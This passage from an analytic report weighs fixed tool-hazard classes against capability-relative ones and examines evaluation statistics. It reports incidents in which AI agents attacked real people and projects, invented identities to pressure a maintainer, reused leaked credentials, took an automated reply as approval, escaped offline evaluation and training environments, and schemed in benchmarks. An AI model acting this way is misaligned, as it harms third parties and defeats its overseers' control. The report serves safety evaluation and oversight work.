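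A fixed class strict enough for strong models will over-restrict weak ones. In the worked example in the previous section, the tool added nearly 14 times as much expected harm with the middle model as with the weak one. A fixed class would withhold the tool from both, and the weak model's users would lose the tool's benefits. Fixed rules can also block harmless work by any model. A classifier that Sidik and Rokach trained to screen tool calls wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

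An unnecessary restriction often does less harm than a break-in, and restricting a weak model may also prevent accidents. Both are reasons to use fixed classes. But the harm from a restriction depends on how useful the tool is. Coding agents, for example, would be much less useful without a shell.

Fixed classes also stay the same when the model changes, which matters because models differ widely in how they use the same tools. Yang and colleagues gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task alone. They made the low-privilege tools fail at first and counted how often a model turned to a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three low-privilege ones. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for three models, including GPT-5.2. Failures made a big difference. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege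 tool first in only five tasks, but in 35 tasks it chose one after trying two of the low-privilege tools.

Such measurements may not carry over even to another test of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56% in the original study and 13% when Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test with a somewhat different setup. An operator who relies on a model's restraint would have to retest it after every change, and might still get an unreliable answer.

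Software that blocks tool calls avoids this problem. In Sidik and Rokach's tests, planted instructions led a small Qwen model to propose shell commands, while a DeepSeek model refused. Their software would have blocked the commands whichever model proposed them.

This independence from the model is lost if the software doesn't enforce the classes. Parkinson and colleagues added privilege labels to the tool descriptions and told models to prefer low-privilege tools, but left them free to choose. With one large Qwen model, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 19% to 51%. With Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 69% to 52%, largely because the model more often failed to finish the task at all.

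Even an enforced class can go out of date as models find new uses for a tool. In Sidik and Rokach's tests, one model tried to read a local file by giving the web-fetching tool the file's address instead of a website's. Their software caught the attempt by checking the address, but a rule that permitted web fetching would have allowed it. Web fetching was one of the four tools they left available for summarising documents. AISI made a larger revision of the same kind when it decided to stop treating internet access as a default, which the next section discusses.

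A fixed hazard class is least informative for general-purpose tools, because the model's capability probably matters most for them. *How are AI agents used?* contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are clear, with a browser, which can download either necessary files or malware. The effect of a browser depends on which actions the model comes up with and can carry out. General-purpose tools also make up a growing share of downloads. According to the study, tracking agents' tools will become less informative if this trend continues, and will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

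Perhaps the strongest argument for fixed classes is that they protect against errors and manipulation as well as deliberate harm, because a model cannot do damage with a tool it does not have. A capability threshold does not protect against damage that nearly any model can do. Fixed classes therefore suit the harms described in the previous section whose hazard stays the same or falls as capability rises.

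Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't appear to be a substitute. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. The training cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67% to 11%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools fell only from 69% to 63%. The other model also became much less willing to do harm, yet its rate of choosing such tools rose from 50% to 61%.

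A list of individual tools misses the harm that combinations can cause. Goel points out that an agent can chain individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. Suppose the clinic's agent can read patient records and fetch web pages. Both are perception tools, in the least worrying part of the classification. Together they can leak the records, because an agent can put data into the address of a page it requests. Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, because 15 tools form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

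Fixed rules can cover some combinations. Goel cites the software developer Simon Willison, who warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. This rule makes no reference to the model, and it would flag the clinic's agent if that agent also reads patients' emails. But the rule works because somebody already knew the combination was dangerous, and a more capable model may find longer chains that nobody has thought to prohibit.

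### Relative to the task or relative to capability?

Least privilege might look like a form of capability-relative hazard, since it also says that the same tool is acceptable in one case and excessive in another. But what varies is the task. Yang and colleagues' definition makes this explicit. Let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of tool *t*, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of tools sufficient for task *x*. Choosing tool *h* is over-privileged if

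*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*) for some tool *l* in *S*(*x*) that the agent has not yet ruled out.

The privilege level depends on the tool, and the set of sufficient tools depends on the task, but neither depends on the model. Under least privilege, an agent gets a shell to deploy software but not to summarise a letter, whether it runs on a weak model or a strong one. A rule based on capability might give the shell only to the weak model, even when both models have the same task.

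The two rules differ most when a task requires a powerful tool. A coding agent needs a shell to run tests, so least privilege allows one, even if the model could use it to break into other machines. Conversely, giving a shell to a weak model that only needs to summarise letters violates least privilege, though the model may be unable to do much damage with it.

The model can also affect which tools are sufficient. Suppose the clinic wants a count of last year's missed appointments. A capable model might get it with a tool that returns one appointment at a time, keeping a correct tally over thousands of calls. A weaker model would lose count and need a tool that exports the whole table. Under least privilege, the weaker model would then get more access. Yang and colleagues avoided this complication by making every tool in their test sufficient for the task by itself.

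Least privilege can remove access that a job doesn't need, but it doesn't determine whether a particular model should have the job. That depends on what the model could do with the remaining access, so some rules, covered in a later section, consider capability and access together.

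## What happened when different models had the same internet access

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models the same internet access in routine tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the tests led to unsanctioned action against real people, nearly all of it by one model. The tests come close to a direct comparison of the models, although that was not their purpose.

### The July tests

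To compare a new *cyber range* with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent can practise attacks. In each run, the agent had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

The agents worked inside isolated virtual machines, but AISI gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. AISI made both choices to see the most that the models could do, and the public doesn't get the models in this configuration.

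On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes to the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

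Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and according to AISI, the deception was a by-product of trying to finish the task. The main agent was skilled enough to mount an elaborate attack, but it aimed the attack at the wrong people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches.

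### How often each model went out of scope

The totals of 17 and 2 are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The number of runs in which anything went wrong is a better measure. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs in AISI's tests, so the other nine affected runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. None of the 44 runs with the other five models was affected.

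| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 11–35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5–15% for Sol. If the two models had the same true rate, Fisher's exact test gives about a 2% chance of a gap at least this wide.

The zero in the last row doesn't mean that the other models never go out of scope. If their true rate is *r*, the chance that 44 independent runs all go well is (1 − *r*)^44. This chance drops to 5% when

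*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 0.066

so 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%, or one run in 15. (This is a one-sided 95% bound.) That is more than twice the rate observed for Sol.

The bound applies to the five models as a group. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of unsanctioned action of up to 28%. A model as prone to such action as Mythos 5 would have nine clean runs about 12% of the time. Bringing the bound for a single model below 1% would take 299 clean runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests of a later model "does not establish reliability across settings".

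The five models behaved better on average than Mythos 5. If they had all shared its 21% rate, the chance of seeing no affected runs in 44 would have been about 3 in 100,000. However, the data aren't enough to establish whether they behaved better than Sol. If one affected run had been assigned at random among the 79 runs that didn't involve Mythos 5, there would have been a 44% chance that it was one of Sol's.

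The July figures therefore set one model apart from the rest. They don't show that the hazard rises steadily with capability, or that there is a capability threshold. AISI's post doesn't name the other five models or report how well any of the seven did at the challenge itself, so readers can't plot the rate against capability.

### Differences other than the model

AISI does not present the split between Mythos 5 and Sol as a comparison. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI's report does not establish that the two models worked under matching conditions, and calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate". We can calculate a rate from the run totals, but the conditions may still have differed between the models.

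The most troubling difference is in the prompts. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If Mythos 5 got more of the faulty prompts, they account for some of its higher rate. They can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

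According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but gave no explicit rule for using the open internet. This omission applied to every model, so it can't by itself explain why the models differed. It does limit how the rates can be interpreted, because a plain instruction to leave outside systems alone might have lowered all of them.

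A rate per run also does not account for how long each agent spent on the task. A model that solves the challenge early, or gives up, has fewer opportunities to misbehave than one that keeps trying for days, and AISI cut some runs short when it shut everything down. Whether to correct for time spent is debatable, because persistence is part of what makes a model capable.

Finally, the runs affected one another. One agent left behind accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. Sol's affected run partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI reports that Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI could not reset the internet between runs, as an operator can with a simulated network, so agents that started later had slightly more to work with and access was not quite the same for all of them.

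This also undermines the 2% figure above, which assumes independent runs. Suppose five of Mythos 5's nine affected runs would have stayed in scope if earlier agents had left nothing behind. The comparison would then be four cases in 43 runs against one in 35, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time.

### Readiness to attack and skill at attacking

Even a perfectly matched comparison would have mixed propensity with capability, because a model that can't register an account or write working code will look restrained whether or not it is. The July rates are closest to the probability of an attempt in the formula for expected harm, and provide little information about the probability of success. None of the ten affected runs did serious damage, but if we treat each as one attempt, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. AISI says that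 in several cases serious damage was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic later ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating propensity. It restarted Mythos 5 and other models from the same point in the transcript of the July incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Differences in the skill needed to reach that point don't affect this comparison, because every model started there. But the 83% probably overstates how unusual Mythos 5 is, because Anthropic picked a point from which Mythos 5 had already attacked once, and the other models had to take over a plan they hadn't made.

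In October, AISI looked again at whether the agent had simply believed its targets were fictional. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated.

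The follow-up makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation and suggests that telling a model the facts about its target may be a weak safeguard. AISI calls this pattern *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model continue, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company. That fits the idea that more capable models are more prone to this behaviour, but the models also differ in their training, and comparing only a handful of them can't show whether capability or training explains the difference.

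### A comparison inside a simulation

In September, AISI compared three OpenAI models in a simulation, where an attack could not reach anyone. The agents again had to carry out a security test, and the researchers recorded whether they completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software to reach the people or systems that use it. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra did this sort of thing more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were off, as they had been in July.

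Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, a gap at least as wide as the one between Astra and Sol would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap between Sol's three attacks and GPT-5.5's none would be much weaker evidence of a difference, because one at least that wide would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

Astra is also the better attacker. In December, AISI ran a harder test of skill called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which affected the test's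 difficulty but is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Because the simulated comparison counts completed attacks, Astra's higher rate may reflect its skill, its readiness to attack, or both. If each model attempted an attack in a third of its runs, and Astra completed 88% of its attempts and Sol 19%, the results would be 29.2% and 6.3%. The results would be the same if both models always succeeded and Astra tried nearly five times as often. The distinction doesn't affect estimates of harm, since the rate of completed attacks already combines skill and readiness, but it matters for choosing a safeguard. Training a model to respect the limits of its task could help if the difference is in readiness. If the difference is only in skill, Sol is just as ready to attack as Astra, and its low rate would be a poor reason to trust it with more powerful tools.

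AISI also varied the instructions in the simulation. When they specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. An explicit rule like this, which was missing in July, would probably not have been enough to stop a model like Astra. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a count of permission requests would have made Astra look like the most cautious of the three.

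According to AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have detected signs that they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model might attack more freely if there are signs that nobody can get hurt, or behave better if there are signs that it is being graded. The July incident happened on the real internet, which makes it hard to dismiss the simulated attacks as just a response to the simulation. But the July runs and the simulation used different tasks and prompts, so the 6% and 3% figures for Sol, for example, don't measure the same thing.

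### How access rules changed

AISI had also given earlier models internet access in its cyber tests. In its account of the incident, AISI writes that the trade-off between risk and realism had been "judged to be acceptable" for those models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The judgement depended on the models' capability and may have been correct at the time, but it went wrong because nothing prompted AISI to reassess it when stronger models arrived. Nothing prompted a review of the instructions either. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to keep away from outside systems.

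AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time they set up a test, so they have to reconsider whether to grant it. It also wants them to limit in advance what a capable model could do, on the assumption that the model may try to exceed its remit. AISI promised to give its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, and to introduce monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

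Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run its future evaluations without internet access. This is stricter than AISI's own August wording, which allows exceptions. AISI did run the December test without internet access.

That test suggests that evaluators can learn a lot about strong models without giving them internet access. Evaluators allowed access in July partly because agents needed to download tools. In December, the agents built or repaired tools themselves, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A weaker model may depend more on downloads, so offline testing could understate its abilities more. We can't tell whether Sol would have done better online, because that requires testing it both with and without access.

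OpenAI went further and changed how it trains its models. In July, its agents had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its higher-capability models, including restricted access to networks and tools. On 23 October, it said it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds.

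The models still get web browsers and other tools, but these now work on a stored copy of the web, so a model can practise searching and using websites without reaching anyone else's server. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing.

Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

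OpenAI's rule combines the two approaches to classifying tools. It depends on capability because it applies only to the most capable models, but it treats all of those models alike, including any that have never misbehaved. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the rule until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. A clean record therefore doesn't qualify a model for access, which seems sensible because a few dozen clean runs can establish little.

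Attempts to take a model offline can also fail. In July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website. OpenAI says the model appeared to use a basic security weakness and did not need a sophisticated escape, so a much less capable model might have done the same.

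Other failures depend on the model's skill. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a way out of the offline environment through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. The company had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it had its own agents look for weaknesses in these services, they gained limited forms of internet access through almost every one, according to Business Standard. A weak model in the same environment would probably have stayed offline, but a strong one may be able to regain internet access after the operator has removed it.

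## Comparing a model with and without a tool

AISI gave every model in its July tests internet access, so the results show how the models behaved with it but not what difference it made. Measuring that difference requires also running each model without internet access.

In the standard design, an evaluator picks several models of different capability and gives each one the same tasks with and without the tool, keeping the prompts and computing budget fixed. If the tasks are harmful, the difference between a model's two success rates indicates how much hazard the tool adds for that model. Comparing these differences across models shows whether the tool's effect depends on the model.

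Evaluations need runs without the tool, because a model that succeeds with a tool might have succeeded without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents that could call tools with versions that couldn't, on harmless perception and reasoning problems, and found few problems that only the agents with tools solved. Many of their tool calls only confirmed an answer or helped with a problem that could be solved without tools.

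*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), which studies how an unnecessary tool affects a model's answers, uses the same question with and without the tool. Keeping the prompt fixed is harder when the task is to use the tool, since "run this in the shell" makes no sense to a model without a shell. One solution is to state only the goal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models make forbidden tool calls, using some prompts that named the tools and others that described only the objective. They also found that changing the general instructions moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. If the instructions change along with the tool, an effect of that size could easily be mistaken for the tool's.

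A fixed budget also matters. If a model gets more time when it has the tool, the extra time alone may improve its performance. The budget also has to be large enough for a strong model to make use of the tool, an elicitation problem that a later section covers.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 runs in each condition and records how often they complete a harmful task. The numbers are invented:

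| | Without tool | With tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Stronger model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The tool adds 30 points more for the stronger model than for the weaker one. Statisticians call this difference between the differences an *interaction*. Its standard error combines the random variation in all four cells:

standard error = √[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100] ≈ 0.081

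The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 to 46 points. With only 25 runs per cell, the interval would run from −2 to 62 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the tool helps both models equally.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size *d* at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about

runs per cell = 7.85 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells) / *d*²

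where *p* is the success rate in each cell. For the 30-point interaction, that is 57 runs per cell, or 228 in total. If the stronger model reached only 40% with the tool, the interaction would be 10 points, and the evaluator would need about 510 runs per cell, or more than 2,000 in total. Such a small interaction may also depend on the choice of scale. The tool would multiply the weaker model's odds of success by 2.25 and the stronger model's by 2.67, which is nearly the same effect.

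Interactions are generally harder to detect than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of an average-effect estimate from the same data. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found in simulations that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

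When each model is tested separately, a significant result for only one does not reliably show that the tool matters only for that model, though this is a common inference. Suppose the tool raises both models' success rates from 10% to 20%, and each model gets 100 runs with the tool and 100 without. Each test then has about a 50% chance of reaching significance, so about half of such experiments will produce a significant result for one model and not the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that this inference is one reason so many studies of interactions appear to have worked.

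These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at the same task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that treating repeated attempts as independent understates the standard error. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the standard error of the comparison, because comparing results task by task removes some of the variation caused by task difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both effects.

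The correction can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent study by Messing, which found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. In the invented example, the interval of 14 to 46 points would become 4 to 56 points if its standard error were 40% too small, and −10 to 70 points if it were 60% too small.

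### Two models are not enough

An evaluator who tests only two models can show that the tool's effect differs between them, but even with many runs can't tell whether the difference comes from capability or from something else, such as training. To link the effect to capability, the evaluator needs to test several models, preferably from the same family so that they differ less in other ways.

*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) made this comparison on a harmless task, finding the causes of faults in software services. It gave four Qwen models a tool that does more of the analysis for them, in addition to a more basic one. From the least to the most capable model, the share of cases in which the model identified the type of failure rose by 4.3, 4.9, 15.0 and 23.0 points. The models also located the fault more often, by 4.7 to 30.3 points, but those gains did not follow the order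 of capability.

Four gains would fall in the same order as capability by chance once in 24 times. Since the study measured two outcomes, the chance that this would happen for at least one is about 8%, if the outcomes are independent. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that more capable models gain more from a tool, on one of the two outcomes. A similar experiment on harmful tasks would be needed to say the same about hazard.

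### The simulated bank

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) report the closest published experiment on rule-breaking in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They simulated a bank that forbids any single transfer over $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger transfer to get around the limit. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests that encouraged breaking these rules.

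Each model handled every request in three conditions. In one, it could only answer in text, with no tools. In the other two, it had a tool for making transfers and another for writing log files. The bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them go through in one of these conditions, and blocked them in the other. With 50 requests of each of five kinds, the experiment had 50 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,500 instances.

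The baseline requests added no pressure. The "ambiguity" requests presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, and the "complexity" requests required some arithmetic first. The "authority" requests claimed an administrative override, and the "utility" requests described an emergency. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the rules by recommending a violation in text or by attempting or making a forbidden transfer.

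| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Complexity | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The figures with tools must combine the two versions of the bank, because they include rates of 63% and 85%, which are possible with 100 runs but not with 50. Across the five kinds of request, Llama broke the rules in an average of 57% of its runs with tools, and Mistral in 35%.

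Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a primary driver of unsafe behaviour. The high rates are striking because nobody asked the models to evade a rule. In one example, Llama or Mistral (the paper doesn't say which) was asked to move $2,000. Without tools, it replied that the amount exceeded the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

The comparison between the conditions is weaker than it looks, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer and so its rate of violations by action is zero by design. For any model, subtracting that zero leaves the rate with tools unchanged. The text-only runs measure a different outcome, which is whether the model gives advice that breaks the rules. It is also easier for a model to refuse a transfer that it has no means of making.

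The choice of outcome also affects the interaction between tool and model. If the rate without tools is zero by design, tools add 57 points to Llama's rate and 35 to Mistral's, a gap of 22. If the text violations are the baseline, tools add 57 and 28 points, a gap of 29. In a better control, the model would give the same kind of output in both conditions, such as a decision to transfer a stated amount or refuse, but would be told in only one of them that software will carry out the decision.

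The paper's abstract says that both models "maintain perfect compliance in text-only settings". That is true of Llama, but the paper reports text violations by Mistral in up to 18% of runs. Tools did not increase Mistral's violation rate for the emergency requests, which was 18% with and without them. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the text violations to misreading the rules. That may be right, but misreading could equally explain some of the forbidden transfers.

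They also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the complexity runs but completed them in only 41%, and conclude that guardrails can hide how often a model tries to break the rules. The general point is sound, since blocking a transfer doesn't make the model less inclined to attempt it. But the gap between these two figures may not reflect a difference in behaviour. The reported sample of 100 runs combines both versions of the bank, and a violation could only be completed in the version that permitted it. If Llama attempted violations in 41 of 50 runs in each version, and completed all those that were permitted, there would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations, even though it behaved the same way in both versions.

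Evidence from newer models fits this reading. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with software that only recorded forbidden tool calls, with software that blocked them, and with neither. The models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate in all three conditions. The study also scored text and actions in the same run, which avoids comparing text from one run with actions from another. All six models sometimes refused a request in their final text after making the forbidden call.

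### The same two models in a different order

Llama 3.1 70B has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, and it broke the bank's rules more often. Comparing two older models from different developers can't show that rule-breaking rises with capability, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that it does. A forbidden transfer also takes only one call, so the results probably reflect the models' propensity to break rules more than their skill.

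A larger experiment ranked Llama and Mistral in the opposite order. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched sets of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. On the harmful requests with tools, Llama made an unsafe call 29% of the time and Mistral 35%. The mid-sized Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, at 54%, and the small Command R7B had the lowest, at 11%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the gap between what a model refuses in text and what it does with tools "does not track model size".

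Even within this study, whether Llama or Mistral appears more dangerous depends on the instructions, so an evaluator who tried only one set could have reported either. Gupta and colleagues counted how many of the requests that each model had refused in text led to an unsafe call once it had tools. With neutral instructions, the rate was 37% for Llama and 25% for Mistral. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it was 25% for Llama and 49% for Mistral. In a separate analysis of 300 harmful requests with tools, the rate of unsafe calls was 61% for Llama and 32% for Mistral.

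A low rate of unsafe calls does not necessarily mean that a model is careful. Command R7B had the lowest rate of the five models, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also reluctant to use tools for harmless requests, calling one on 40% of them, compared with 83% for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording along with the tools. Their text-only requests never mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so the wording may account for part of the difference. Looking only at refused requests is also a problem, because a model that refuses a request once may comply when it gets the same request again. Some refusals would therefore fail to carry over even if the tools had no effect. Running the text-only condition twice would show how many. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift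 in Language Models* includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

### Why scores with different tools can't be compared

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to replace these experiments with a comparison of published scores. Such a comparison would use one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that gives models a shell and another that doesn't, and it would take less work than running the experiments.

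They classified 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. One of the six features they recorded is the "capability envelope", meaning what the test lets the agent do, which this report calls affordances rather than capabilities. Of the 40 benchmarks, 26 offer a fixed set of tools, seven offer broad or extensible tools such as a shell, six also let the agent plan over many steps with a lasting memory, and one allows only text. The fixed sets also differ from each other. AgentHarm has 104 made-up tools for tasks such as fraud, while InjecAgent, which tests how agents handle planted instructions, has 79 different ones.

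A single tool can greatly change a model's score. Li and colleagues cite a study of *scheming*, which is when an agent covertly pursues its own goals. Removing one tool in that study cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. If one laboratory tested its model with that tool and another tested its model without it, their scores would be almost useless for comparing the models.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 recent models on four benchmarks to compare how the benchmarks ranked them, and the rankings differed. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm, where it fully carried out 74% of harmful tasks, but the safest on AgentDojo, where instructions planted by attackers worked 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest misconduct rate, 12%, on ODCV-Bench, which gives agents a shell and pressures them to meet a target, but the planted instructions in AgentDojo worked on it every time.

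Kendall's *W*, which measures overall agreement and is 1 if all rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would predict. But InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to this result, because 10 of the 11 models in the calculation tied at zero. The benchmarks also differ in the kind of harm, the source of the pressure and the method of scoring, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the tools alone. Separating the effect of the tools would require running one benchmark with several sets of tools.

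As in AISI's tests, a model may also score well because it lacks skill. Li and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", a phrase they borrow from another benchmark's developers. They recommend comparing safety only between models that do equally well at harmless tasks, which would have exposed Command R7B's reluctance to use tools. This method is less suitable for measuring how hazard changes with capability, because it removes the variation in capability that the evaluator wants to study. For that purpose, it is better to report every model's results on both harmless and harmful tasks, with and without the tool.

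### When the AI is the tool

The same design works when the tool is an AI model and its user is a person. In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many in each group complete a task. The difference is the AI's contribution, or uplift. The trial needs separate groups because a person, unlike a model, would remember the first attempt when repeating the task. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

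*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, the one with 153 participants mentioned earlier in connection with CSIS. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model parts of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

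The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the estimate of the AI's effect is very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

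Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the AI made no difference.

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate calls for some caution. But people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, even though they weren't more likely to finish. A small or moderate benefit seems most plausible, and an average benefit much above 2.6 times seems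 unlikely for these models and users.

The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Participants may also not have got the most out of the AI. Two fifths of them never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more use alone might not have helped, because people who used the AI more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check this.

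### Varying the person as well

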